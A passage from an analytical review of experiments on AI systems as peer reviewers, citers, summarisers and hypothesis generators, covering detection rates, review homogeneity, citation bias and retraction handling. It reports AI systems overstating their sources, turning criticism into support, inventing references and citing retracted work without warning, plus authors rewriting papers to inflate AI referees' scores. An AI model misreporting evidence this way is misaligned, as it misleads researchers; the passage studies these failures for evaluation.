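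The models also reviewed the original articles. They recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews (75.6%), with rates for individual models ranging from 17.5% to 100%. Each model wrote 200 reviews, so the most lenient gave 35 of these harsh verdicts and the harshest gave 200. The other two gave the remaining 370, which means each gave at least 170. Three of the four models therefore recommended major revision or rejection for at least 85% of the articles, while the fourth gave milder verdicts on most of these. Verdicts that vary so little from paper to paper don't help an editor choose between papers.

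Hamroun treats these harsh verdicts as a sign of low specificity, meaning that the models flag sound papers as flawed. This assumes that articles in leading journals are sound, which publication doesn't prove. A referee who had demanded major revision of the arsenic-life paper, for instance, would have been right. Referees at these journals also often ask for major revision of papers they later accept, so a model that treats a finished article as a new submission may simply be imitating those referees. Still, it's hard to believe that all 200 articles needed major work. The verdicts show that the models apply very different standards, but not which standard is right. The detection rates are better evidence because Hamroun knew that the flaws were there.

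Other tests have produced both worse and much better results. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI referees missed errors that the researchers had verified, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received. Supplying the figures raised the scores slightly and reduced error detection. But *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a news report for the Russian science magazine N + 1, describes a test in which language models were better than people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies. Claude Opus 5.5, a successor to the model in the Harvard experiment, scored 99%. Hamroun's figures are therefore not an upper limit on what AI can detect.

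### Why the experiments disagree

Comparisons on ordinary journal submissions have produced conflicting results. King and Worthington cite two from 2026. For 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal, the human referees raised more detailed and more varied points of substance than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews came from AI. They scored the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini higher than the human reviews on five of seven criteria. Differences in the models, their instructions and the way reviews were judged could together explain most of the conflict.

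The choice of model makes a large difference even when everything else stays the same. *all accept no reject evaluating llms as peer reviewers* (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 137 manuscripts. o3 and GPT-5 accepted roughly 67%, about as many as the human referees had, while others were far too lenient and accepted more than 98%. Three of Hamroun's four models were very harsh, so AI referees are neither generally lenient nor generally harsh.

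The models' instructions also affect the results. King and Worthington's models had to help an author improve a draft, and the reviewers' guidelines discouraged them from dwelling on whether it was good enough for a particular journal. Hamroun's models had to recommend a decision. *FLAWS* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for finding errors in scientific papers, credits *ReviewerGPT?* with showing that the models of 2023 were poor at spotting flaws when asked for a general review, and did better when asked specifically for errors. Hamroun asked for peer-review reports, so the same models might have found more of the planted flaws if told to search for them. Journals mostly ask referees for general reviews, however, so the lower figures may be closer to what an editor would get.

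The tool built around a model can also change how cautious the model's reviews are. The project page *CMU Paper Reviewer* compares three public AI reviewing tools on 78 papers. The project's own tool had a precision (the share of criticisms counted as valid) of 95.5%, against 59.8% and 57.6% for the other two. But it made only 4.7 criticisms per paper, against 11.1 and 18.6 for the others. An editor who wants few false alarms would therefore choose a different tool from one who wants nothing overlooked.

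The studies differ most in how they measured review quality. King and Worthington's judges mainly decided which review was more useful, and a clear, thorough and constructive review can be useful even if it misses an error that invalidates the paper. The *BMJ Open* study measured the variety of points raised, which a reader comparing two reviews for overall quality may hardly notice. In the CMU project, scientists assessed each criticism separately. By that standard, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human referee on 48.6% of papers, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 32.1%. These results are impressive, but far from the near-total victory at Harvard. The Harvard experiment used a newer model, so part of the difference may be real progress.

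Some researchers instead test AI referees against journals' decisions. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to assess finance papers from two major 2024 meetings, then checked which papers the top three finance journals published within two years. Papers that the model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published in those journals. Only its judgements of correctness and exposition helped predict publication; those of originality and significance did not.

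The model had evidently learned something about what these journals reward. But scoring it by its agreement with the journals counts the journal as right whenever the two disagree. This would penalise an AI referee for noticing an error that the human referees had missed, which is when the AI would do the most good. It also rewards the model for sharing the referees' mistakes. If both were too easily impressed by good writing, the model's predictions would improve without any improvement in error correction.

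For this reason, Clanuwat (2026) argues in *Beyond Imitation* that researchers should judge AI referees more by how well they detect errors than by how closely they imitate people. The paper introduces a benchmark that automatically inserts logical contradictions into conference papers, which lets researchers test many systems on the same errors with little effort. However, contradictions are fairly easy to define, and a careful reader can find them from the text alone, without knowing the field.

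Many of the errors that do lasting damage are unlike planted ones. A referee needed some knowledge of chemistry or microbiology to doubt the arsenic-life paper. The background assumptions Longino describes are even harder to plant, because the experimenter may share them. A high score on planted errors shows that a referee can catch the kinds of error someone thought to plant, but it may be a poor guide to how well the referee catches other kinds.

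### How alike AI reviews are

Journals and conferences rarely rely on a single referee, so Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when many reviews come from AI, in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They presented the paper at ICML and used data from ICLR, both leading machine-learning conferences. ICLR's 2026 round had 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers, and an AI-text detector had labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. For a more controlled comparison, the team also had AI systems write new reviews of 60 of the papers.

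To measure similarity, Baumann and colleagues used a program that turns each review into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Reviews that discuss similar things in similar language get similar embeddings, and two reviews score 1 if their embeddings point in exactly the same direction. For similarity within a paper, they averaged the scores of all pairs of its reviews (six pairs for a paper with four reviews). For similarity across papers, they compared reviews of one paper with reviews of another. The table gives the averages and the effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

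| Reviews compared | Human | AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ICLR reviews, different papers | 0.467 | 0.486 | 0.29 |
| Simulation, same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 | 1.47 |
| Simulation with Claude, different papers | 0.470 | 0.553 | 1.41 |
| Simulation with GPT-5.1, different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 | 3.55 |

The effect in the real reviews is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.29 means a random pair of AI reviews is more alike than a random pair of the others about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An effect size of 1.47 raises this to about 85%.

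Real reviewers probably use various models and instructions, whereas the simulation used a single prompt. The "human" group in the first row also includes reviews that people wrote with AI help, which would hide part of any difference. The real reviews are a better guide to the present, when individuals choose their own tools, and the simulation to what would happen if a conference gave every paper to the same AI system.

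Part of the similarity across papers comes from stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, and GPT-5.1's most common phrase appeared in 13.3%. No phrase appeared in as many as 1% of the human reviews. Boilerplate in the summaries can't fully explain the similarity, because the effect size within papers rose when Baumann and colleagues looked only at the weaknesses and questions in each review. It rose from 1.47 to 1.93 for the AI reviews and from 0.29 to 0.35 for the real ones.

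In the simulation, the AI referees' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.49) than with the human referees' scores (0.15). GPT's scores averaged 7.3 and Claude's 6.1, compared with 4.3 for the human referees.

### Whether similar reviews mean shared errors

Baumann and colleagues conclude that AI referees lack the variety of perspective that peer review depends on. They accept that human referees are inconsistent and biased, but argue that human errors partly cancel out, while AI errors go in the same direction. Their argument depends on how correlated the errors are, as the formula for the effective number of referees shows. But they measured how similar the reviews' text and scores were, which can differ a good deal from how similar their errors were.

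Similar text is the weaker evidence of whether referees catch errors, because two referees who both spot a paper's fatal flaw will write similar reviews, while two who both miss it may write about entirely different matters. A stock question also does little harm in a review that makes the important criticisms. Similarity of text mostly shows how much a second review adds for an author who has read the first.

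The scores are more informative, although two referees may give similar scores because both recognise a good paper. A rough calculation can separate this effect from shared errors or tastes. Suppose that all the AI referees are equally accurate and that their errors are unrelated to human errors. The correlation between AI and human scores should then equal the AI scores' correlation with true quality multiplied by the human scores' correlation with true quality. If human scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the observed 0.15 correlation between AI and human scores implies that AI scores have a correlation of 0.3 with quality. Quality would then explain only 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) of the 0.49 correlation between AI referees, and shared errors or tastes would explain the other 0.40.

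Quality could explain the entire 0.49 only if AI scores had a correlation of 0.7 with quality and human scores had one of only about 0.2. Human referees would then be very poor judges. That is possible, but committees in the NeurIPS experiments agreed more often than they would by chance, which is unlikely if human referees are that poor, unless human referees also share errors with each other. On balance, the scores suggest that AI referees share some errors. How many depends on how good human referees are, which nobody can measure without an independent standard of quality.

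Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI review scores predict whether a paper is accepted. Among 8,015 ICLR papers with at least one human and one AI review, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82.2% of the time (an AUC of 0.822). For AI scores, the figure was 71.0% (an AUC of 0.710). The researchers present this gap as a practical downside of algorithmic monoculture.

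This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Area chairs read the human reviews before recommending a decision, so those scores predict acceptance partly because they influenced it. Area chairs read the AI-generated reviews too, but may have discounted any they recognised. Each paper had about four reviews and only a fifth of all reviews were AI-generated, so the human average was usually based on more reviews and therefore less noisy. The NeurIPS experiments also suggest that a conference's decision is a poor measure of a paper's soundness.

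Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, examined 2,000 papers from four AI conferences and found that recent GPT and Claude models draw about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, the supplementary material at the end of a paper. Human referees draw only 8.4% of theirs from it and focus more on the core idea and its presentation. The models' criticisms often involve fine technical details that aren't central to the paper.

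This difference helps a panel that includes both AI and human referees, because few humans check an appendix closely and errors there can easily survive. But if AI referees replaced the human ones, the whole panel would focus on the same parts of a paper, and a weak central argument might get less attention than a missing detail in the appendix. Models from two competing companies showed the same tendency, so a conference would not avoid the problem by using models from both.

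The other study, *LLM-REVal* (2025), used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as referees. Its results suggest that AI referees may give lower scores to papers whose main contribution is to expose failures, risks or limitations, even when human experts scored those papers about the same as papers that proposed new methods. Papers that expose failures are one of the main ways a field learns of its mistakes. If many conferences relied on referees with this bias, corrections would be harder to publish than the claims they correct.

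### Higher scores without better science

Authors can also exploit a shared weakness. Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 papers without adding any experiments, then submitted the original and rewritten versions to AI referees. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and refereeing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination.

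The changes in the rewritten papers were mostly stylistic, such as more words of emphasis and more hedging. Many of the substantial changes added interpretations that the experiments did not support, and a referee concerned with error correction should have lowered the score for those. The researchers acknowledge that AI can also make papers easier to read, which referees could reasonably reward. The researchers didn't run the same test on human referees, who may also be susceptible to polished prose, so the experiment doesn't show that AI is easier to fool than people are.

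The experiment does show that the weakness carries over from one model to another. An author who finds a style that AI referees like can therefore use it everywhere, whereas learning to please one human referee helps little when the next paper goes to someone else. The rewritten papers also became more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.497 to 0.529. If many authors did this, scores would no longer distinguish between papers, and authors would have changed their writing without gaining an advantage. Readers who treat unusual wording or an awkward explanation as a sign that something needs checking would lose the most.

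### Testing panels of referees

Researchers would have to run planted-error tests on panels as well as single referees to find out whether AI referees would miss the same errors. The detection rates of individual models don't show how much their misses overlap. In Hamroun's test, the best model found 60.5% of the flaws and the worst found 17.0%. If the worst found only flaws that the best also found, the two together would catch 60.5%. If their misses were unrelated, they would catch 67.2%, and if they never found the same flaw, they would catch 77.5%.

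As with averaged scores, the best single referees may not make the best panel. An editor therefore can't choose a panel from a ranking of individual referees, such as the one from King and Worthington's experiment.

A suitable experiment would give the same papers, some with planted errors and some without, to panels of equal size. One panel might consist of human referees and another of several runs of one model. Others could combine different models, people and AI, or people who draft their reports with AI. Researchers would record how often at least one referee on each panel found the error, and compare this with the rate expected if referees missed errors independently. They would also count the false alarms each panel raised on the unaltered papers. False alarms matter more for panels than for single referees, because each additional referee can raise more of them as well as find more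 errors.

The errors should range from statistical slips to assumptions that only a specialist would question, since the referees on a panel might catch different errors of one kind but all catch or miss the same errors of another. An editor should then read the reports and make a decision, because an error that referees find still goes uncorrected if the editor overlooks it. Four long AI reviews full of minor complaints about the appendix could make the editor more likely to do so.

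## Experiments on how AI cites and summarises the literature

Readers can catch an error that referees missed, but only if they come across the evidence against it. They find much of that evidence through citations and summaries, and AI systems now help to choose citations and write summaries. Researchers have run controlled experiments on both tasks, though many of these experiments used models that are now out of date.

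### How citations attract more citations

In 1968 Robert Merton observed that scientific credit tends to go to people who already have plenty of it. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price modelled the idea mathematically for papers and called it cumulative advantage. Scientists find papers through other papers' references, so in his model a paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to the citations it already has plus one, which gives uncited papers a chance.

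A large gap in citations can arise by luck if each citation makes a paper more likely to get the next one. Suppose two papers are equally good and neither has been cited yet. Each has a one-in-two chance of getting the first citation. Whichever gets it has a two-in-three chance of getting the second, and if it gets that too, a three-in-four chance of getting the third. After ten citations, every split from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely, so one paper has at least eight of the ten about 55% of the time. If each citation were a coin toss, that would happen only 11% of the time.

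A small but steady preference for one paper grows in effect when citations attract more citations. Suppose papers A and B start with nine citations each, the field adds 20 a year, and whoever chooses the references favours A by a factor of 1.5. If existing citations had no influence, A would get 60% of the new citations every year. Because they do, A's share rises from 60% in the first year to roughly 71% in the fifth and 76% in the tenth, and it keeps rising.

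AI can enter this loop at three points. First, it picks which of the available papers to cite, and any preference it has works like the factor of 1.5. Second, it describes the cited papers, so it can present a disputed claim as accepted. Third, later models learn from papers that earlier models helped to write, and search tools retrieve those papers as evidence.

The loop can help error correction because famous papers attract critics, as the arsenic-life paper did. But a paper that refutes a well-known claim usually starts with far fewer citations than the paper that made the claim, so cumulative advantage works against it.

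### A preference that eleven models share

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models selecting papers would still favour certain ones if they could not see which were famous. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. They kept each paper's title and abstract but invented new author names, shuffled the publication years, and hid the journals and citation counts.

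For each of 120 tasks, a model received 30 of these papers, drawn at random, and wrote a short review or position piece citing at most ten of them. The researchers tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. They compared each model's citations with a simulated baseline that picked the same number at random from the same papers.

Under random choice, the most-cited tenth of the papers received 15.6% of the citations, which is more than 10% because some papers are picked more often by chance. When the models chose, the top tenth received between 23.3% and 30.2%. Each model also left between two and 20 papers uncited, although each paper came up about 30 times, while random choice left almost none uncited.

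When the researchers removed the limit of ten citations in pilot runs, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference. A shared preference should therefore do the most harm where space is limited, as in a short introduction or a chatbot's answer.

The models largely favoured the same papers. The average correlation between two models' preferences was 0.65, or 0.71 after correcting for noise, and it was only slightly lower for models from different companies than for models from the same company. All eleven models cited the same paper in 2.5% of cases, which would almost never happen if their choices were independent.

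Using a mixture of models therefore helps less than one might hope. Alemohammad and colleagues measured how many more references two bibliographies shared than they would by chance. Spreading the work evenly over all eleven models left 72% of the average model's excess. This is close to the prediction of the formula for averaging referees, in which eleven equally strong preferences with a correlation of r between them should leave (1 + 10r)/11 of the excess, or 68% to 74% for correlations of 0.65 to 0.71. The best mixture the researchers could find left 55%, mainly because it excluded the eight models that concentrated citations most. Using only the model that concentrated citations least left 60%.

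The shared preference seems to come from what the abstracts say. When other models reworded every title and abstract, GPT-5 mini still favoured almost exactly the same papers. When the researchers moved the abstracts to different records, the preference moved with the abstracts. The invented surnames and years accounted for only about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences.

The models tended to favour papers on core methods and theory over papers on applications, such as one on detecting objects in 3D. This could slow error correction, since a method's weaknesses often show up when people apply it to new problems. But the experiment covered only one topic and did not test whether the neglected papers contained criticism.

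### The comparison with human experts

The models' shared preference might reflect good judgement, if some papers really are more worth citing. To test this, the researchers gave 53 of the same tasks to eight people who knew the field. The tenth of papers that these experts cited most received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% under random choice. (Both figures are higher than in the full experiment because there were fewer tasks.) The models' equivalent share on these tasks was 24.5% to 31.9%. The experts only had to select papers, so the researchers also asked the models for just a list of references. The models' choices remained concentrated.

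This comparison relies heavily on one person, who did 41 of the 53 tasks. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that a preference shared by the experts could be up to about 7.5% as strong as the average model's and still go undetected, but this estimate mostly reflects that person's choices. The other seven experts did only 12 tasks between them, too few to show much about how experts in general choose.

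The experts' choices also looked oddly random. When the researchers split the tasks in half, the papers the experts favoured in one half did not predict those they favoured in the other. Someone with firm views on which papers matter would have been more consistent. Perhaps the main participant chose papers to suit each task, or chose in a hurry. The experiment gives strong evidence that the models share a preference, but only weak evidence that human experts lack one, and it doesn't show whose choices were better.

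### When models cite papers by other models

Alemohammad and colleagues also ran the experiment over repeated rounds, adding 120 papers generated by the models to the collection each time. They used eight OpenAI and Google models, because Anthropic's did not keep to the limit of ten citations over many rounds. By the twelfth round, a set of 30 papers contained two or three real ones on average.

At the start, the models cited a real paper 33% of the times they saw it. By the end, this had risen to 63% on average, and to 92% for one model. Yet real papers' share of all citations fell from 100% to about 16%, because each set contained so few of them. Either measure alone would give a misleading picture of what was happening to the real literature.

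Competition is part of the reason. If a model is more likely to cite real papers than generated ones, a real paper has the best chance of being cited when most of its rivals are generated. The researchers checked this within single rounds by comparing each paper's results when it happened to face more or fewer real rivals. In the model with the strongest effect, each additional real rival cut a paper's chance of being cited by about three percentage points.

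Individual models also favoured some generated papers over others, but the correlation between models was only 0.20 for these papers, compared with 0.68 for real ones. This fits with the models having learned their shared preference from the published literature, though Alemohammad and colleagues leave its origin open.

The researchers drew every set of 30 at random, so being cited never made a paper more likely to appear again. Despite the repetition, the run therefore did not reproduce the citation loop that Price described. It shows the effect of a fixed preference as generated papers dilute the literature. To measure how much feedback would strengthen the preference, the researchers would have to make cited papers easier to find, as real search tools often do.

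### When criticism becomes support

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI as a writer. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing and removed the sentences that contained citations, one at a time. For each missing sentence, they gave a model the sentences before and after it, the section heading, the paper's title, and the number of works it had cited, and told the model to write a replacement with the same number of real references. This produced a human and an AI version of each of nearly 64,000 sentences.

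Another model labelled each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it, or only mentioning it. Contrasting sentences made up 19% of the human citations and 10.7% to 17.2% of those written by the six models tested. Where the human author had written a contrasting sentence, the models wrote a supporting one in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases. Where the human had written a supporting sentence, they wrote a contrasting one in 3.6% to 7.6% of cases.

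In one example, a paper cited work showing that language models fail to use "theory of mind", an understanding of what others think, when making decisions. GPT-5.1 cited a different paper instead and wrote that language models can show such abilities. A reader of the AI version would not learn about the disagreement.

The labelling model might have rated AI-written sentences as more supportive than they were, so three people labelled a sample of the sentences without seeing the model's labels. By majority vote, 18% of GPT-5.1's sentences were contrasting, compared with 26% of the human-written ones, and 55% were supporting, compared with 37%. Neither giving GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract nor letting it search the web much changed how often it wrote a contrasting sentence.

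The task is still harder than ordinary writing assistance. A scientist who asks for help can usually say which results they disagree with. The model had no such guidance, and the most typical sentence in a given place is seldom critical. The "contrasting" label also covers more than criticism, since it includes citing a rival method to report a better score. The experiment is most informative about cases where an author lets a model choose and describe the references with little supervision.

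The models also chose older and more popular papers than the human authors did. The popularity gap was largest in supporting citations, where some models picked papers with about four times as many citations as the authors' choices. The age gap was largest in contrasting citations, where the models' choices were 1.6 to 3.3 years older. The human authors, by contrast, used their newest and least-cited sources when they disagreed with someone. Older papers are less likely to contain the latest objections.

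The models' choices could be better than people's in one respect, because they might introduce authors to evidence from outside their own circle. Liu and colleagues built a network linking researchers who had written papers together. The human authors cited themselves or direct collaborators in 7% to 10% of cases, and did so most when they wanted support. The models chose work by these authors or their direct collaborators in at most 1.6% of cases. However, the researchers could trace such links for only about a quarter of the human citations and even fewer of the models'.

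All six models are now out of date, and some, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small. The experiment needs repeating on current systems, especially those that read the sources before citing them.

### Famous references and invented ones

Models can also cite papers that don't exist, and some of these references have reached published work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten models for references in four fields, without letting them search, and checked the resulting 69,557 references against three databases. The share left unconfirmed ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

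Many of these were real papers with mistakes in their details. When Naser accepted looser matches, the range fell to between 9.3% and 23.8%. The models tested were mostly small or old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems that can look up their references. But every model did worse when asked for recent work than for classics, and corrections often depend on the newest evidence.

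The real references were mostly to well-known papers. Their median citation count ranged from 359 to about 1,130, depending on the model, while the median paper in these fields has 50 to 100 citations. Authors also favour well-known work, so comparing the models' references with all papers exaggerates the models' bias. Comparing them with what authors cited, as in the masked-citation experiment, is fairer.

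Naser found that invented references can be filtered out by keeping only those that several models suggest. Of the titles that only one model suggested, 16.5% were confirmed in the databases, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more suggested. This filter would make each reference list more accurate but less varied, because it would also remove real papers that only one model suggests. Looking up each reference in a database would catch the inventions without reducing variety.

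When models can see the authors' names, the names can also influence which papers they choose. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) gave models real references with invented male or female names. GPT-4o favoured papers with male names when the numbers of men and women were unequal, and most of the models did so when men were the majority and the list was long. With equal numbers, none showed a significant bias. The models tested are several versions old.

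### Summaries that claim more than their sources

Scientists who don't read a paper rely on others to tell them how far its findings extend. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee examined whether 4,900 summaries by ten models preserved the limits of the original claims.

They looked for three kinds of change. A summary might drop a quantity and make a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective". It might restate a past-tense result about the people studied in the present tense. Or it might turn a finding into advice, such as that doctors should recommend a therapy, when the paper reported only that patients had benefited from it.

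Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 already contained a general conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models more likely to draw a general conclusion. Using a setting that makes a model's output less random cut the odds of a general conclusion by 76%.

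Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The odds of containing a general conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles themselves in this respect.

Not every such change is an error. Textbooks, for example, rightly state well-established findings in the present tense. The study measured whether a summary was broader than its source, not whether the broader claim was false. But the lost details matter for error correction, because a reader who doesn't know that a trial included only older men won't think to ask whether the result holds for anyone else.

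*Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that language models rated general scientific conclusions as more credible than either laypeople or scientists did. This may explain why models write such conclusions themselves.

All ten models in the 2025 study have since been replaced. This problem is common in AI research and easy to miss because authors often describe their results as being about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of papers that evaluate AI, estimates that 52.5% of abstracts do this.

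*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tests much newer systems, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. The researchers call a claim "smoothed" if it has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited sources, taken together, justify. In one report, a system concluded that one way of generating images was more promising than another. A paper it cited reported that people preferred the first method's images, but also included a test in which that method scored lower than the other.

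To find such claims, the researchers extracted each report's main conclusions. One AI agent then searched the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched them for evidence against it or limits on it. An automated judge compared each conclusion with all the evidence and scored it from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe. The table gives the results on the largest of their four sets of questions.

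| System | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open-source) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open-source) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Newer models therefore still have the problem, but its severity varies greatly between systems. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but individual systems did not smooth more in the reports where they cited more. Singha Roy and colleagues found that reading the sources can reduce smoothing, but this does not fully explain the differences between systems, since Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and still had one of the best scores.

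The ranking of the systems is more informative than the percentages, because an agent told to look for limitations will find some for almost any conclusion, and a stricter or more lenient judge would change every figure. The test also compared AI systems only with each other. Human authors overstate their sources too, so the test can't show whether replacing a human review article with one of these reports would make the literature more misleading.

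### Retracted papers in AI answers

Retractions provide a clearer test because a journal has officially withdrawn the paper. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models about 161 retracted papers that had received a lot of attention online. The models had no internet access, but the journals had retracted all the papers at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%.

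All three models missed the same 125 retracted papers. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have had about 98 in common, so this is another case of correlated error. The models wrongly called a paper retracted in only 55 of about 49,000 clear answers about unretracted papers.

The models could not make up for this by spotting the flaws themselves. When Thelwall prompted them to look for clear errors in methods, Gemma flagged at least 97% of the papers in every journal as having some.

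*Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes an earlier test in which Thelwall and others asked ChatGPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers. None of the model's 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns.

One likely cause is that training data often contain a retracted paper but not its retraction notice. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) estimates that a large public collection of scientific papers used to train models includes about 12,200 retracted ones, and that for 79% of them nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. Human authors overlook retractions too. Gracia sampled 397 retracted papers and found that 53% were cited at least a year after their retraction.

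Gracia then tested whether models can use a correction when given one. The test used European Union laws, not scientific papers, and gave models the original and corrected versions of a passage. Without labels, five models picked the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When the prompt gave dates and said which version was the correction, the four larger models picked it 99% to 100% of the time. This suggests that the models lacked information more than the ability to use it. However, such labels make the task very easy, and the experiment did not add them to training data. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops tools of this kind.

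Systems that search for sources should have access to information about whether a paper has been retracted, since retraction notices are public. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They asked five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, from a general question about the topic to a direct question about why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 papers. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, which are made for researchers, did not answer all five correctly for any paper.

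The scoring was strict. One wrong answer out of five counted as a failure, as did calling a paper "controversial" instead of retracted. The tools look better on the more practical question of whether they included a retracted paper without warning in an overview of its topic. Microsoft Copilot did this for two of the 15 papers and ChatGPT 5 for three, but SciSpace did it for eight.

A tool that is better at finding papers can rely on retracted work more often if it doesn't check for retractions. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked chatbots 93 questions based on retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o was the best at identifying the paper behind a question, and it based 74 of its answers on retracted work. Grok 3 did so for 53 answers and DeepSeek for one.

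Developers can fix much of this quickly. An article from *MIT Technology Review*, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a June 2025 test with questions about 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of them without a warning, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources and cited only five in a later test. The librarian Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, found that Ai2's tool and Elicit flagged a well-known retracted paper on mentorship, while SciSpace and some others did not. This was only one paper, but it shows that a tool can flag one retraction and miss others.

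*Dead Science Walking* proposes scoring AI systems by dividing the number of retracted papers a system cites as support without a warning by the total number of its supporting citations, then subtracting the result from 1. A review with 100 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, would score 0.98, but it could still be badly wrong if those two papers supply the main evidence for its conclusion. The paper therefore suggests that the score is most useful for disputed or fraud-prone topics.

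These tests all use official retractions, but most mistaken claims are never retracted. A failed replication usually appears as a separate paper, with no notice attached to the original, so an AI system has to find it, match it to the same claim, and judge which result is more convincing. From 2012 to 2025, a tool that checked only for retractions would not have flagged the arsenic-life paper, even though two groups had already failed to replicate its findings.

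## Experiments on AI-generated hypotheses and data analyses

To find evidence against a claim, scientists have to think of a test and analyse the results, and AI systems now help with both. Most studies comparing AI-generated hypotheses with human ones found less variety in the AI's. In other studies, researchers gave AI agents data that human teams had already analysed. The agents' methods varied a good deal, but a user could steer some agents towards a preferred conclusion.

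### Why ideas have to be judged as a set

Suppose a disease has one true cause among ten equally likely candidates, none yet tested, and six laboratories each ask an AI system for a new hypothesis. If it gives them all the same one, a judge who compared each proposal with the literature would give all six full marks for novelty, but together the laboratories would have only a 10% chance of testing the true cause. That chance would be 47% (1 − 0.9⁶) if each laboratory picked a cause at random, and 60% if each tested a different one.

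Concentrating on one hypothesis can be useful, because error correction needs replication as well as new ideas. The results of six tests of the same hypothesis can be checked against one another. The hypothesis that the AI system suggests most often might also be more likely to be true. If it had a better than 47% chance of being the true cause, the laboratories would do better to test it than to pick at random. Novelty scores for single ideas can't show whether its chance is that high, or even that the system suggests one hypothesis more often than others.

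### What AI agents propose

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared 219,655 AI-generated ideas with human papers from 155 research areas in 12 fields. They combined five language models with five ways of using them, from a single request to systems in which several AI agents debate proposals or enter them in a tournament. Each run started from five related papers published between 2020 and 2025. Most of the systems could search for more papers, but only ones that already existed when the starting papers came out. All the prompts asked for novel ideas.

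Tang and Yang turned each text into an embedding, as Baumann and colleagues did with AI reviews, and measured the distances between the embeddings. In the first row of the table, the human texts are papers from the same research area. In the other two rows, they are later papers that cite at least one of the starting papers.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two texts in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
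| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The first row is the best evidence about variety. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers, and this gap appeared in every field except mathematics. Mixing models would not have closed the gap, because ideas from two different models were only 0.570 apart on average. Four of the five models were small open-weight models, but the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas.

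The gap in the second row is larger but harder to interpret. The AI systems had to build on all five starting papers, whereas a later paper counts if it cites even one of them, perhaps only for a technique, so it may be about a different topic.

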